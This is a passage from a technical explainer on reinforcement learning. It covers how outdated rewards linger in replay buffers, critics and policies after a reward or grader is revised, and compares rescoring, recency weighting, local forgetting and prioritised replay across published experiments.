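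In Phase 3, both agents could access the whole map again. With the buffer kept, they still performed poorly, and neither exceeded 80% of the best possible return in any setting that Wan and colleagues tried. They report this failure only for the kept buffer. They also extended Phase 3 for DreamerV2, but the agent still didn't leave the worse target.

The averaging result predicts much of this. DreamerV2 trained for 1 million steps in Phase 1, 500,000 in Phase 2 and 1 million in Phase 3. If it spent the same share of its time at T1 throughout, Phase 1 records made up two-thirds of the records at T1 after Phase 2 and 40% after Phase 3. The effective reward at T1 was then 3.0 after Phase 2 and 2.2 after Phase 3, still above the reward of 2 at T2. PlaNet trained for 300,000, 250,000 and 250,000 steps, which gives an effective reward at T1 of about 2.1 after Phase 3. On these figures, even a table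 would still have given T1 a higher value than T2 at the end of Phase 3.

A table would have switched to T2 after about 1.5 million steps of Phase 3. If DreamerV2 still preferred T1 well after that, something else must have contributed, such as too little exploration. The comparison with the cleared buffer doesn't rule out too little exploration, because the agent also got 50 new episodes of random actions when the buffer was cleared. Wan and colleagues had noticed that more random episodes helped DreamerV2 find the better target initially.

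### What reward did DreamerV2 predict at T1?

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* repeats the arm test and gives approximate values for these predictions. At the end of Phase 2, DreamerV2 with a large FIFO buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1. With a small FIFO buffer, it correctly predicted about 1 but had completely forgotten the reward at T2.

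DreamerV2 trained for 1 million steps before the reward at T1 changed from 4 to 1, and for 1.5 million steps after. If the buffer kept everything and the arm spent the same share of its time at T1 in both phases, old records made up 40% of those at T1, and the effective reward was 2.2. It would have been 2.5 if the buffer had held equal numbers of old and new records at T1.

The mixture would be equal only if the arm had spent 1.5 times as large a share of its time at T1 before the change as after it. The arm more likely spent a larger share of its time there after the change, because it couldn't leave the zone around T1. If the buffer had started to discard its oldest records, it would also have held a smaller share of old ones, which would bring the average below 2.2.

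The difference between 2.2 and 2.5 may mean little, because the higher figure is an approximate value from a map of predicted rewards. The network had also spent a million steps learning a reward of 4, so it may not yet have fully adjusted to its data. Both values are above 2, so the predicted choice of target is the same either way. The measurement shows that old records kept the prediction well above the true reward, but it isn't precise enough to confirm the averaging formula.

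The same paper gives stronger evidence that the data caused the failure. With a buffer that deletes old records only near new ones, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, retained its reward prediction for T2, and came close to the best possible return in Phase 2. DreamerV2 could therefore plan a new route once its world model was correct.

### The dilemma between interference and forgetting

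DreamerV2's predictions show interference with the large FIFO buffer and forgetting with the small one. A buffer of the right size might avoid both problems, and *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting* tried several sizes on an 8 by 8 grid, with 300,000 steps before the reward changed and 1.5 million after. With the two largest FIFO buffers, which held 900,000 and 1.8 million records, the agent came close to the best possible return in Phase 2 and then got worse.

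The paper's explanation is that for a while most of the buffer's records at T1 are new and the buffer still covers the rest of the grid, but it then discards its records from Phase 1, so the network forgets what it learned from them. This fits the buffer of 900,000 records, which loses its last Phase 1 record 900,000 steps into Phase 2. It doesn't fit the buffer of 1.8 million, which never discards anything because the experiment lasts only 1.8 million steps.

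A more likely cause in that case is dilution. By the end, only one in six records came from Phase 1, and all the others came from a corner of 2 by 2 squares. Random draws from such a buffer include fewer and fewer examples from the rest of the grid, so a network trained on them may start to forget those examples even though they are all still in the buffer.

Wan and colleagues got a similar result with a neural-network version of Dyna on the car task. Their best setting used a buffer that could hold all 3 million steps and drew half of each batch from records that contained a reward. The agent still learned an inferior policy in Phase 2. Its model was forgetting the reward at T2, and they observed that it would forget that reward completely with further training.

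LoCA makes the dilemma more severe than in most training runs, since few agents spend more than half of their training in one small area. But an ordinary agent can create a milder form of the same imbalance without a one-way boundary. If it always heads for T1, it collects very few records of T2, and a FIFO buffer will eventually hold almost none.

### Opposite goals in one buffer

In Kessler and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the agent settled halfway between two opposite targets. The experiment used ten random seeds, and each run lasted 120,000 steps. The buffer could hold a million records, so it never discarded any.

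These numbers allow a closer check of their claim that an agent with a shared buffer "will not converge". The agent trained on the two tasks alternately, in six blocks of equal length. At the end of each block, the first task's share w of the buffer was 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and 50%. Under the squared penalty assumed earlier, and if nothing else affects the reward, the angle with the highest effective reward is

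$$\theta = 90^\circ \times (2w - 1),$$

which gives 90°, 0°, 30°, 0°, 18° and 0°. The swings become smaller because each new block is a smaller part of a growing buffer. If the tasks continued to alternate, the best angle would converge to 0°, which is where the agent settled.

The claim would be right for a FIFO buffer that held only the latest block. The agent's objective would then change with every switch, and the best angle would move between +90° and −90° for as long as the tasks alternated. Whether the agent converges therefore depends on what the buffer discards as well as on the conflict between the rewards.

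Kessler and colleagues also produced the conflict without reinforcement learning. They made images that each contain two handwritten digits, and trained a network to name the top-left digit and then, as a second task, the bottom-right one, so each image had two correct labels, one per task. A network with a single output layer lost almost all its ability on the first task, even with established methods for preventing forgetting. Giving each task its own output layer solved the problem.

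Their method for reinforcement learning, OWL, uses the same idea. All tasks share the lower layers of the network, but each has its own final layer, called a head, which predicts values for that task. OWL empties the replay buffer whenever the task changes, and it penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. During training it needs a signal when the task changes. At test time it can identify the task by trying different heads and favouring the one whose predictions best match the rewards it receives.

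Kessler and colleagues tested OWL on small mazes where a wall with one opening separates the agent from the goal. The agent sees only a few squares around it, so different mazes can look identical at the start. With three mazes, the agent with one head and a shared buffer had a median success rate of 0% at the end, with quartiles of 0% and 100%. Kessler and colleagues attribute this to interference, but the buffer held 1 million records and the agent spent 1 million steps on each maze. If the buffer discarded its oldest records first, it no longer held any from earlier mazes by the end of training on each maze. The agent may then have simply forgotten the earlier mazes and solved only the latest one.

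Their larger test avoids this problem. It used five tasks and gave the shared-buffer agent a buffer of 4 million records, enough for a full round of all five. It also included an agent called Full Rehearsal, which kept all its old data but had a separate buffer and head for each task.

| Agent | Keeps old records? | Median success, five wall mazes | Median success, three wall mazes and two with a locked door |
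|---|---|---|---|
| One head, shared buffer | Yes | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, told the task at test time | No | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL, working out the task | No | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Full Rehearsal | Yes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Full Rehearsal did best even though it trained on old records throughout. The old records did no noticeable harm when they and the new records trained separate heads, so the failure in the top row probably comes from fitting one set of predictions to conflicting records.

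The mazes match the case of a revised reward less closely than the pendulum does, because the walls move between tasks and the same action can lead to a different place as well as a different reward. Kessler and colleagues also wanted an agent that could still do every earlier task. But a developer who has fixed a faulty grader does not need a head that predicts the old scores, although the old data might still help train the layers the heads share.

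### When only the goal moves

*The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent, built on DreamerV2, that trained for a million steps in a world of four rooms and then for another million after the goal was moved. The walls and everything else stayed the same. In three of the four runs, the agent only ever solved one of the two tasks and did badly on the other. In the fourth, it alternated between solving one and solving the other.

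No run ended in a compromise like the pendulum's. We would expect this from the averaging result, because a pendulum halfway between its targets gets partial credit under both versions of the reward, while an agent on a square halfway between two goals earns no reward under either. An agent trained on the mixture therefore does best by pursuing only one goal. Of all these experiments, the run that switched back and forth came closest to not converging, though four runs are too few to show how common this is.

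The main experiments in the same paper use tasks whose states don't overlap, such as crossing a river and avoiding monsters. Keeping old experience in the buffer helped the agent remember earlier tasks while it learned new ones. Each record's state identified its task, so the world model could learn a separate reward for each task instead of averaging the rewards.

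## Does rescoring old experience remove the old reward's influence?

Rescoring replaces each stored reward with the score that the current reward version gives to the same record. After a team rescores the whole buffer, old versions no longer contribute to the effective reward at any state and action. But rescoring doesn't undo the training that the networks have already done on the old scores, and the buffer still holds the behaviour of policies trained on the old reward.

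### How PEBBLE rescores its buffer

Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE an exploration phase of 10,000 steps, in which the novelty bonus is the only reward. The agent learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. Its critic trains on replayed records, and its policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly while staying somewhat random. After exploration, the algorithm repeats four steps:

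1. It picks pairs of short clips from the buffer, and a teacher chooses the better clip in each pair. On Quadruped-walk, a simulated four-legged robot, a budget of 1,400 comparisons meant 70 pairs every 20,000 steps.
2. It adds these comparisons to all the earlier ones and trains the reward model, a set of three small networks, on the whole collection.
3. It rescores the entire buffer with the new reward model.
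4. The agent collects new steps, stores each with the reward model's current prediction, and trains on random batches from the whole buffer until the next round of comparisons.

In PEBBLE's published pseudocode, the first rescoring comes directly after exploration. It overwrites every novelty bonus before the agent starts learning the real task, which makes the exploration records useful for that task. Lee and colleagues also added the exploration phase to a competing on-policy method. This improved results on two of three tasks, but only PEBBLE could train its policy on the exploration records afterwards.

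In most of PEBBLE's experiments, the teacher was a script that compared clips by the task's true reward, which never changed, so the successive reward models all estimated the same thing. PEBBLE works less well when a developer decides to reward something different, because it rescores the buffer but never revises the teacher's old comparisons. Suppose a teacher prefers clips like A to clips like B 700 times, then changes their mind and prefers B 300 times. The reward model fits these answers best when it predicts a 70% preference for A, which puts A's total reward above B's by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Rescoring then applies this blend of old and new preferences to every record in the buffer.

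### What happens without rescoring?

Lee and colleagues tested rescoring with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method. They used Quadruped-walk with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per variant. Rescoring greatly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase further improved both learning speed and final performance. They report learning curves but no final scores. The ablation covers only one task, but it shows that old scores can hurt performance even when every reward version estimates the same fixed reward.

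A second ablation froze the rewards for only part of the buffer. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) collected 50,000 steps of random behaviour and labelled each with the lowest possible reward, zero. Their method, SDP, trains the reward model on these labels, then puts the same records into the agent's buffer. Normally, it rescores them along with everything else whenever the reward model changes. On Walker-walk, a task with a simulated two-legged robot, a version that kept the labels at zero did worse than the normal one. This result also appears only as a graph. Muslimani and Taylor suggest that the bias from the wrong labels persists when the labels are frozen but can shrink when an improving reward model replaces them.

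That explanation needs some caution, because the true rewards they measured for random behaviour were close to zero, so the frozen labels were nearly right. Even a small error may have mattered early on, when these records made up most of the buffer. Or the reward model may have given similar new behaviour a score somewhat different from zero, which would have left rewards on two scales in the same buffer.

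Rescoring also can't correct an error that the new reward model shares. In another test, Muslimani and Taylor labelled a fully trained agent's behaviour with zero reward, and SDP failed. SDP's base algorithm rescores the buffer, but the reward model had learned from the incorrect zeros and would tend to repeat them.

Rescoring all old experience is still common in preference learning. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, kept two buffers for a robot that moves among people and rescored both with each new reward model. They stored human demonstrations without rewards so that a clumsy demonstration wouldn't count as good behaviour just because a person had produced it.

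*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) applied the same approach to traffic lights at a simulated junction. A language model, instead of a human teacher, compared stretches of traffic by throughput and carbon emissions. A small reward model learned from these comparisons and rescored every stored record after each update.

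### Rescoring at each revision or at each draw

An algorithm can compute the reward afresh whenever it draws a record for training, instead of rescoring the whole buffer at each revision. This suits adversarial imitation learning, in which a network called a discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. The discriminator trains alongside the agent, so the reward can change at almost every step. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, made this kind of learning off-policy and reduced interactions with the environment by a factor of ten on average. If the buffer holds a million records and a batch holds perhaps a thousand, scoring only the batch means scoring a thousand records after each change to the discriminator instead of a million.

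PEBBLE's settings favour the other choice. On Quadruped-walk, there were 20 rounds of comparisons. If the first came directly after the 10,000 steps of exploration, the buffer held 10,000 records at that point, then 30,000, then 50,000, and so on up to 390,000. Rescoring it each time takes

$$10{,}000 \times (1 + 3 + 5 + \dots + 39) = 4{,}000{,}000$$

scorings. Between the first round and the last, the agent takes 380,000 steps. With one update per step and 1,024 records per update, scoring at each draw would take about 389 million scorings, or 97 times as many, because the algorithm would score the same records again and again under an unchanged reward model.

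Rescoring the buffer takes one grader call per stored record at each revision, while scoring records when they are drawn takes one call per draw. A third design combines the two by storing each record's score with the version number of the reward that produced it, and calling the grader only when a drawn record's version is out of date. Each record then needs at most one call per revision, and records that are never drawn need none. This design also avoids the pause in training that a full rescoring pass requires to keep batches from mixing old and new scores.

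When the grader is a large language model, it matters more whether developers rescore the whole buffer after each change or rescore outdated responses only when they are drawn. Suppose a buffer holds 50,000 responses and the developers revise the rubric 20 times. Rescoring the whole buffer after each revision takes a million judge calls. If the run draws 1,024 responses per update and makes ten updates between revisions, rescoring only the outdated responses it draws takes at most 10,240 calls per revision, or about 205,000 in all.

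Rescoring takes even less computation with a small reward model. Zhao and colleagues asked their language model for 1,024 comparisons every 5,000 steps, which would be about 20,500 comparisons over 100,000 steps. Scoring every stored record with the language model after each of those 20 rounds would have taken about 1.05 million judgements. However, the stored rewards are then only a small network's estimates of what the language model would have answered.

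### When is rescoring impossible or unreliable?

Rescoring needs a grader that can run again and a record of all the grader's inputs. PEBBLE meets both conditions because its reward model is a network whose inputs are all stored in the buffer.

Human ratings often fail the first condition. If people rated responses from one to five for helpfulness and the developers now care about accuracy, someone would have to read the responses again. In Muslimani and Taylor's user study, a participant's session lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, even with tasks chosen to need no more than 48 comparisons per algorithm. A reward model trained on a few new ratings can rescore the remaining responses, but this replaces human judgements with predictions.

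The reactions of live users are harder to replace. A user who pressed thumbs-up was responding to one answer at one moment, perhaps after trying its advice. If the developers later decide to base the reward on whether the advice worked, they can't tell that from the button press, and they may be unable to reach the user.

Missing context causes a similar problem. For example, a judge can't apply the reworded citation rubric to a stored response unless it can also read the cited source. In Zhao and colleagues' traffic system, the agent observes the signal phase and the density and queue in each lane, but the description given to the language model also includes the number of vehicles that passed and the carbon they emitted. A buffer that held only observations would therefore be enough to rescore with the small reward model, but not to get a new judgement from the language model.

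Some scores depend on an environment that no longer exists. For example, a checker might have inspected a website or database after the agent changed it. If the team kept the agent's actions but not the resulting state, a new checker has nothing to inspect. Repeating the actions helps only if the website or database still responds the same way.

A noisy judge can rescore old responses, but its new scores will contain new errors. Suppose a pass-or-fail judge is wrong on 10% of responses, at random and independently each time. Two passes over the same buffer will then disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the records, even if nobody has revised anything. A team comparing scores from before and after a revision could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the new rubric. Taking the majority of several calls reduces the noise but multiplies the compute required.

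Noise in the comparisons also damages the reward model that does the rescoring. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues used simulated teachers that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, or chose at random with odds that depended on the rewards. PEBBLE often did poorly with these teachers, as did the on-policy method they tested. Rescoring therefore probably didn't cause the problem, though it didn't prevent it.

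### Why must returns and advantages be recomputed too?

In one-step Q-learning, correcting a record only requires changing its reward, because the critic supplies the rest of the target during training. Many systems also store quantities calculated from several rewards, and these reflect the old reward until they are recalculated. For example, a stored three-step return with rewards of 0, 0 and 4 and a discount of 0.9 is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. If the last reward falls to 1, the correct return is 0.81, but a program that updates only the reward field leaves 3.24 in place. Sampling priorities based on rewards and stored value estimates like MuZero's must also be recalculated.

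Group-relative advantages are harder to update because changing one score changes every advantage in the group. Suppose four responses to a prompt scored 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so their advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A developer then fixes the checker that rejected the answer "0.5", and the third response turns out to be correct.

| Response | Old score | Old advantage | New score | New advantage |
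|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Second | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Third | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |

Three of the four scores stayed the same, but all four advantages changed. If a program recalculates only the third response and still uses the old mean, that response gets +0.5 and the group's advantages sum to +1 instead of 0. Training then pushes up too many responses. To get the correct advantages, the program has to rescore all four responses together. A buffer that keeps individual rollouts, like the one Yoo and colleagues built, might no longer contain the rest of the group.

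### What remains in the critic and the policy?

After a perfect rescoring, the critic still makes the predictions it learned from the old rewards, and those predictions are part of its own training targets. Suppose an agent can stay at a target and collect a reward at every step, and a revision cuts that reward from 4 to 1. With γ = 0.99, the value of staying was 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400 and should now be 100. The first target after rescoring is 1 + 0.99 × 400 = 397. If every update fits its target exactly, the estimate after k updates is

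$$100 + 300 \times 0.99^k,$$

which takes 339 updates to come within 10 of the correct value.

When Q-values are stored in a table, the old reward's remaining influence eventually disappears for every action in the buffer, because Q-learning on the rescored records converges to the same values whatever its initial values. If the reward comes only at the end of an episode, the correction takes one pass through the table for each step leading up to the reward.

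Deep learners usually correct their errors more slowly. SAC computes its targets from a delayed copy of the critic, and in PEBBLE this copy moves 0.5% of the way toward the critic after every second update. In the example of the agent that stays at a target, the error in the copy would shrink by 0.005% with each move, even if the critic always fitted its targets perfectly. With one update per step, the copy moves 10,000 times between rounds of comparisons, which leaves e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of the error when the next reward model arrives. This is close to a worst case, because almost all of the value comes from the critic's own predictions.

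With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched the performance of SAC trained on the true reward from the start on three walking and running tasks. Any influence its earlier reward models had left in the networks did no lasting harm to its score. However, those models all estimated the same reward, so the critic seldom had to unlearn something completely wrong. The largest change comes after exploration, when the learned reward replaces the novelty bonus. In the pseudocode, the buffer and policy carry over at that point, but the critic is new.

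A policy can also retain a behavior after the reward for it has gone. In on-policy learning with two possible answers, the average update toward the better one is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its current probability. If the old reward has driven that probability down from 0.5 to 0.001, the update is about 250 times smaller. A rescored record of the better answer lets the policy learn from it without producing it again, but the correction for policy lag can remove almost all of the record's effect. For example, if the policy that generated the record gave the answer a probability of 0.2, the importance ratio is 0.001/0.2 = 0.005.

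One remedy is to discard the networks and keep the buffer. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied agents that rely too heavily on their earliest experience and learn less from what comes later. Periodically resetting the agent's networks greatly improved performance on many tasks, and the agent recovered quickly after each reset because it could retrain on its buffer. Periodically emptying the buffer badly hurt performance. L2 regularisation and dropout, two standard ways of preventing overfitting, didn't match the results of the resets.

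The paper concerns early experience, not revised rewards, but its resets can be combined with rescoring. Rescoring corrects the data, and a reset removes what the networks learned from the old scores. Rescoring has to come first, because otherwise the reset networks would learn the old reward again. For a language model, a reset means going back to a checkpoint from before the old reward had any effect, which also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

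### What remains in the stored behaviour?

Even with correct scores and new networks, the buffer contains only the experience that earlier policies generated. In the two-goal test, rescoring would give T1 its new reward of 1, but it couldn't add records of places the agent never went.

Stored behaviour also carries information about the reward that shaped it. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, when they tried to reproduce a training run from its saved responses. The original run trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 256 problems, and a program marked every response right or wrong. The training algorithm, MaxRL, resembles GRPO but gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. Sheng and colleagues saved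 all 1,000 batches, about 4.1 million responses, then retrained the original base model on them in several ways.

They first repeated the reinforcement learning updates with the stored rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose at first but fell almost to zero by step 100. With importance ratios capped at 2, accuracy followed the original run until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered. The replay failed because of policy lag, and rescoring would not have helped, since the checking program never changed and the stored rewards were already up to date.

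Sheng and colleagues trace the failure to the baseline, the average score that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. For a given problem, the replayed update pulls the model toward the correct responses in the archive, but the baseline also pushes it away from every response in the archive. In the original run, this push averages out to zero because the responses come from the model being trained. In a replay, small numerical differences soon make the new model diverge from the old one, and the push then widens the gap.

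They next dropped the rewards and trained the base model to imitate every saved response, right or wrong, with one update per batch in the original order. The imitating model followed the original learning curve closely. Averaged over the run and over different numbers of attempts per question, the gap was 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four tests. A model can thus acquire most of what another model learned from a reward without receiving a score itself. Each batch came from a policy shaped by all the earlier rewards, so its responses reflected those rewards.

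The last few batches were often enough. The table shows the gap to the original run's final model in percentage points, averaged over different numbers of attempts per question. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles with its own training run, and the GSM8K result comes from a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M.

| Test | Before training | After imitating all batches | After imitating the last batches |
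|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 (last 1) |
| AIME25 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 (last 1) |
| Knights and Knaves | 71.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 (last 1) |
| GSM8K | 22.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 (last 50) |

The order of the batches made a large difference. When Sheng and colleagues replayed them in reverse, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, as the model imitated the latest responses. It then fell back to about 57% as the model reached the earliest ones. Shuffling the archive gave a result in between. Imitating old behaviour can therefore undo later progress. By the same logic, enough training on fresh behaviour should displace what a model learned from an outdated archive.

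Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a smaller model that had no part in the original run, scored about as well on two mathematics tests after training on the saved responses as it did after training on new responses from the final trained model. A developer who abandons a model because of a faulty reward could therefore pass on the fault by training its successor to imitate the old responses.

This last point is an inference, because the study never revised a reward. How much it matters depends on how the learner uses the stored behaviour. Imitation copies padded answers whatever score the current rubric would give them. Reinforcement learning on correctly rescored data discourages padding, provided the archive also contains unpadded answers for comparison. Filtering falls between the two. If a developer rescores the archive and imitates only the responses that pass the new rubric, the padded answers disappear,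 but the rest still come from a policy trained on the old rubric.

Rescoring is weakest against habits that the new reward neither encourages nor penalises. Suppose the old rubric also made the policy write long answers, and length does not affect scores under the new one. Long and short answers of equal quality then get the same score, so the rewards don't push the policy toward shorter answers. The habit could last for the rest of the run, even though every score in the buffer is current.

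## Can recency weighting or selective deletion solve the problem?

A team that can't rescore its old experience can give it less weight or delete it. Both methods work best for states the agent keeps revisiting, because new records replace the old ones. If the agent doesn't revisit a state, a rule based on age leaves the learner with either the old reward or no data for that state.

### How fast does the old reward fade?

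Suppose the reward changes once, and the agent visits every state-action pair as often after the change as before. The share of data from before the change is then the same for every pair, and it depends only on how the buffer weights or deletes its records.

A full FIFO buffer of N records deletes one old record for each new one. After n new records, N − n old ones remain, so the old share is 1 − n/N. If a buffer never deletes records and held T when the reward changed, it holds T + n after n new records. Its old share is then T/(T + n), which never reaches zero.

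With exponential weighting, a record's weight halves every h steps. When the reward changes, the old records have all the weight. After t more steps, the weight of each has fallen to 2^(−t/h) of its value at the change. If the buffer goes back many half-lives, the total weight stays constant, so the old records' share of it is also 2^(−t/h).

In the two-goal test, the learner changes goals when the old share at T1 falls below a third. For each rule, the table shows when the share falls below a third and when it reaches 1%.

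| Rule | Old share | One third | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FIFO buffer, N = 1,000,000 | 1 − n/N | 666,667 new records | 990,000 new records |
| Keep everything | T/(T + t) | 2T steps | 99T steps |
| Exponential weighting | 2^(−t/h) | 1.58h steps | 6.64h steps |

If the reward changes after a million steps, a buffer that keeps everything needs two million more steps before the share of old records falls to a third. Exponential weighting with a half-life of about 420,000 steps reaches a third at the same time as the FIFO buffer. But a million steps after the change, the FIFO buffer holds no old records, while old records still make up 19% of the weighted data.

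None of these rules fully solves the problem when the reward changes often. If it changed every 20,000 steps, as in PEBBLE, and nobody rescored the buffer, a FIFO buffer of a million records would hold scores from 50 versions of the reward, and the latest version would never account for more than 2% of them.

The formulas fail when visits aren't steady. In the two-door building example, every record of the unused south door is old. Exponential weighting reduces the weight of each record, but their average is still 4. A FIFO buffer eventually deletes the records, but the door's table entry then stays at its last learned value because nothing updates it. A network's prediction may drift in a direction that depends on what else the network is trained on. Neither method can reveal that the south door's reward is now 1.

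### What does a smaller buffer cost?

The simplest way to discard old scores faster is to use a smaller FIFO buffer. If the buffer holds 100,000 records instead of a million, the share with old scores falls below a third after about 67,000 new records. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a small buffer hurts performance when the reward never changes.

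"Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay" (Fedus et al., 2020) varied the buffer's size and the age of its oldest record for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 14 Atari games. It measured a record's age by its policy lag, the number of updates made since the record was collected. DQN's standard settings make one update for every four steps, so a buffer of a million steps goes back 250,000 updates.

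With one update every four steps at each buffer size, Rainbow's median result was 32% worse with a buffer of 100,000 records than with the standard one million, and 29% better with ten million. A developer who shrinks Rainbow's buffer to discard old rewards would therefore get worse performance whenever the reward stays the same. The size of this loss depends on the algorithm, though, since the original DQN gained nothing from the tenfold larger buffer.

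Younger data generally helped when the buffer size stayed the same. In a buffer of a million records, cutting the maximum age from 250,000 to 25,000 updates improved the median result by 17%. But the agent then needs ten times as much new experience, taking 40 steps per update instead of 4. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two games with very rare rewards, agents with the largest buffer instead did worse when it held only recent data, apparently because they no longer found the rewards.

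These results show the effects of policy lag and of having more or less data. When the reward is revised, a large buffer also keeps old scores for longer, which has to be weighed against its benefit.

### Deleting only near new records

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* describes a buffer that deletes the oldest record in the neighbourhood of each new one, rather than the oldest in the whole buffer. This avoids both interference and forgetting, as long as the algorithm can tell which records are neighbours.

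It learns this from random behaviour at the beginning of training. A network f turns each state s into a short list of numbers, and training minimises

$$\|f(s)-f(s')\|^2+\Big(\beta-\sum_{\bar s}\|f(s)-f(\bar s)\|^2\Big)^2,$$

where s′ is a state one action away from s, and the states s̄ are 128 others drawn at random. The left-hand term pulls s and s′ together. The other term pushes the random states away until their squared distances from s add up to about β, a positive constant. States that the agent can reach from each other in a few actions therefore get similar numbers. The network then stays fixed, and the algorithm handles each new record as follows:

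1. It computes the distance between the new record's state and the state in every stored record.
2. It collects all the stored records whose distance is below a threshold, D.
3. If there are at least K of these neighbours, it deletes the oldest.
4. It adds the new record.

Each neighbourhood works like a small FIFO buffer that replaces old records only when the agent visits it. On the 8 by 8 grid, the learned distance separated all 256 combinations of position and direction, and each neighbourhood held K = 100 records. After m visits, the fraction of old records in a neighbourhood is therefore 1 − m/100, which falls below a third after 67 visits. The zone around T1 covers 4 of the 64 squares, so even when every record there is new, about 94% of the buffer is still old. Those old records do no harm because the reward changed only at T1.

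PlaNet and DreamerV2 need a further step because they train on sequences, and deleting one record would leave a gap. Their version stores the sequences separately from a list of usable starting states. When the rule removes a state from the list, the algorithm blanks that step's reward in the stored sequence, and the world model skips the reward prediction there. The model can still learn from the step's image and movement. This works well when the reward is revised, because only the stored reward is out of date.

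| Task | Local-forgetting buffer | Largest FIFO buffer | Adapted and stayed adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | about 30,000 records | 4.5 million | Only with local forgetting |
| 8 by 8 grid | about 25,600 records | 1.8 million | Only with local forgetting |

Small size alone doesn't explain this, because a FIFO buffer of 25,600 records failed on the grid. A reservoir buffer, which keeps a uniform random sample of everything the agent has seen, also failed on the car task. It retains old rewards from T1, and new records from the zone gradually replace those from the rest of the map. On the arm task, PlaNet adapted with local forgetting as DreamerV2 did, and DreamerV2 still adapted when the targets took new positions in every episode.

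All these tasks are easy to explore, and the arm needs only about 25 actions on average to reach a target. In a harder environment, random behaviour might never reach many areas, so the learned distance would be unreliable in them. The distance would also need updating if the environment's layout changed. The search for neighbours compares each new record with the whole buffer, although the buffer can be small.

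The rule's distance also compares only states and ignores actions, so a new record of turning left can delete an old record of turning right. If the agent always turns left in some state, the buffer eventually loses every record of the alternative. The agents on the car and grid tasks chose a random action half of the time, which kept all the actions in the buffer, but an agent that has come to repeat the same action in each state wouldn't do this.

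Local forgetting also depends on which answers the policy still writes. It would quickly remove the old score of a padded answer if the policy still writes such answers, but not the old zero on "0.5" if the policy has stopped writing answers like it.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) takes a different approach to the same test. Its agent maintains several partial models, each covering only certain aspects of the environment, and uses them to adapt to local changes.

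### Training more often on unfamiliar records

A buffer can keep everything and still favour new data through its sampling. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, gave each record the priority

$$p = c\,\beta^{v} + (|L| + \epsilon)^{\alpha},$$

where v counts how often the agent has trained on the record and L is the world model's error on it. The chance of drawing a record is proportional to p. They set c to 10,000 and β to 0.7, so the count part drops by 30% with each replay, from 10,000 after the first to about 11 after the twentieth. A new record therefore gets a burst of training, whatever it contains. After that, its priority depends mostly on how badly the model still predicts it.

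In the main test, an agent explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a ball appeared. The agent had no task and earned reward only for seeking out things its model couldn't yet predict. When the replay priority combined the count and error terms, the agent touched the ball for the fifth time after about 50,000 steps. Uniform sampling took more than six times as long. The count term alone took about 220,000 steps, and the error term alone took about 180,000.

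Kauvar and colleagues also tested whether the agent forgets. They removed the ball after 1.5 million steps and measured how well the world model still predicted scenes from test episodes. Clearing the buffer at that point made the prediction errors much larger. The agent with Curious Replay showed no sign of forgetting, because it kept its old records and occasionally replayed them.

The environment changed in these experiments, but the reward rule did not. An old image of the empty arena is still a correct record of an empty arena, so it doesn't contradict the new images of the ball. But after a reward change, the same image can have a reward of 4 in one record and 1 in another. Kauvar and colleagues say that their method isn't tailored to changing rewards, and name the LoCA test as a direction for future work. The count part should help with changing rewards, because old records have already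 been replayed many times. The error part could hurt, because a model that has learned the new reward makes large errors on the old records.

### Can surprise favour outdated rewards?

The same worry applies to prioritised replay, an older method for choosing records by surprise. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, measured surprise by the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the critic's prediction and its target. The chance of drawing record i is

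$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon,$$

where α sets how strongly surprise counts and ε keeps every chance above zero. New records enter with the highest priority so far. This made learning faster on most Atari games, where a large error usually means that the critic has something left to learn.

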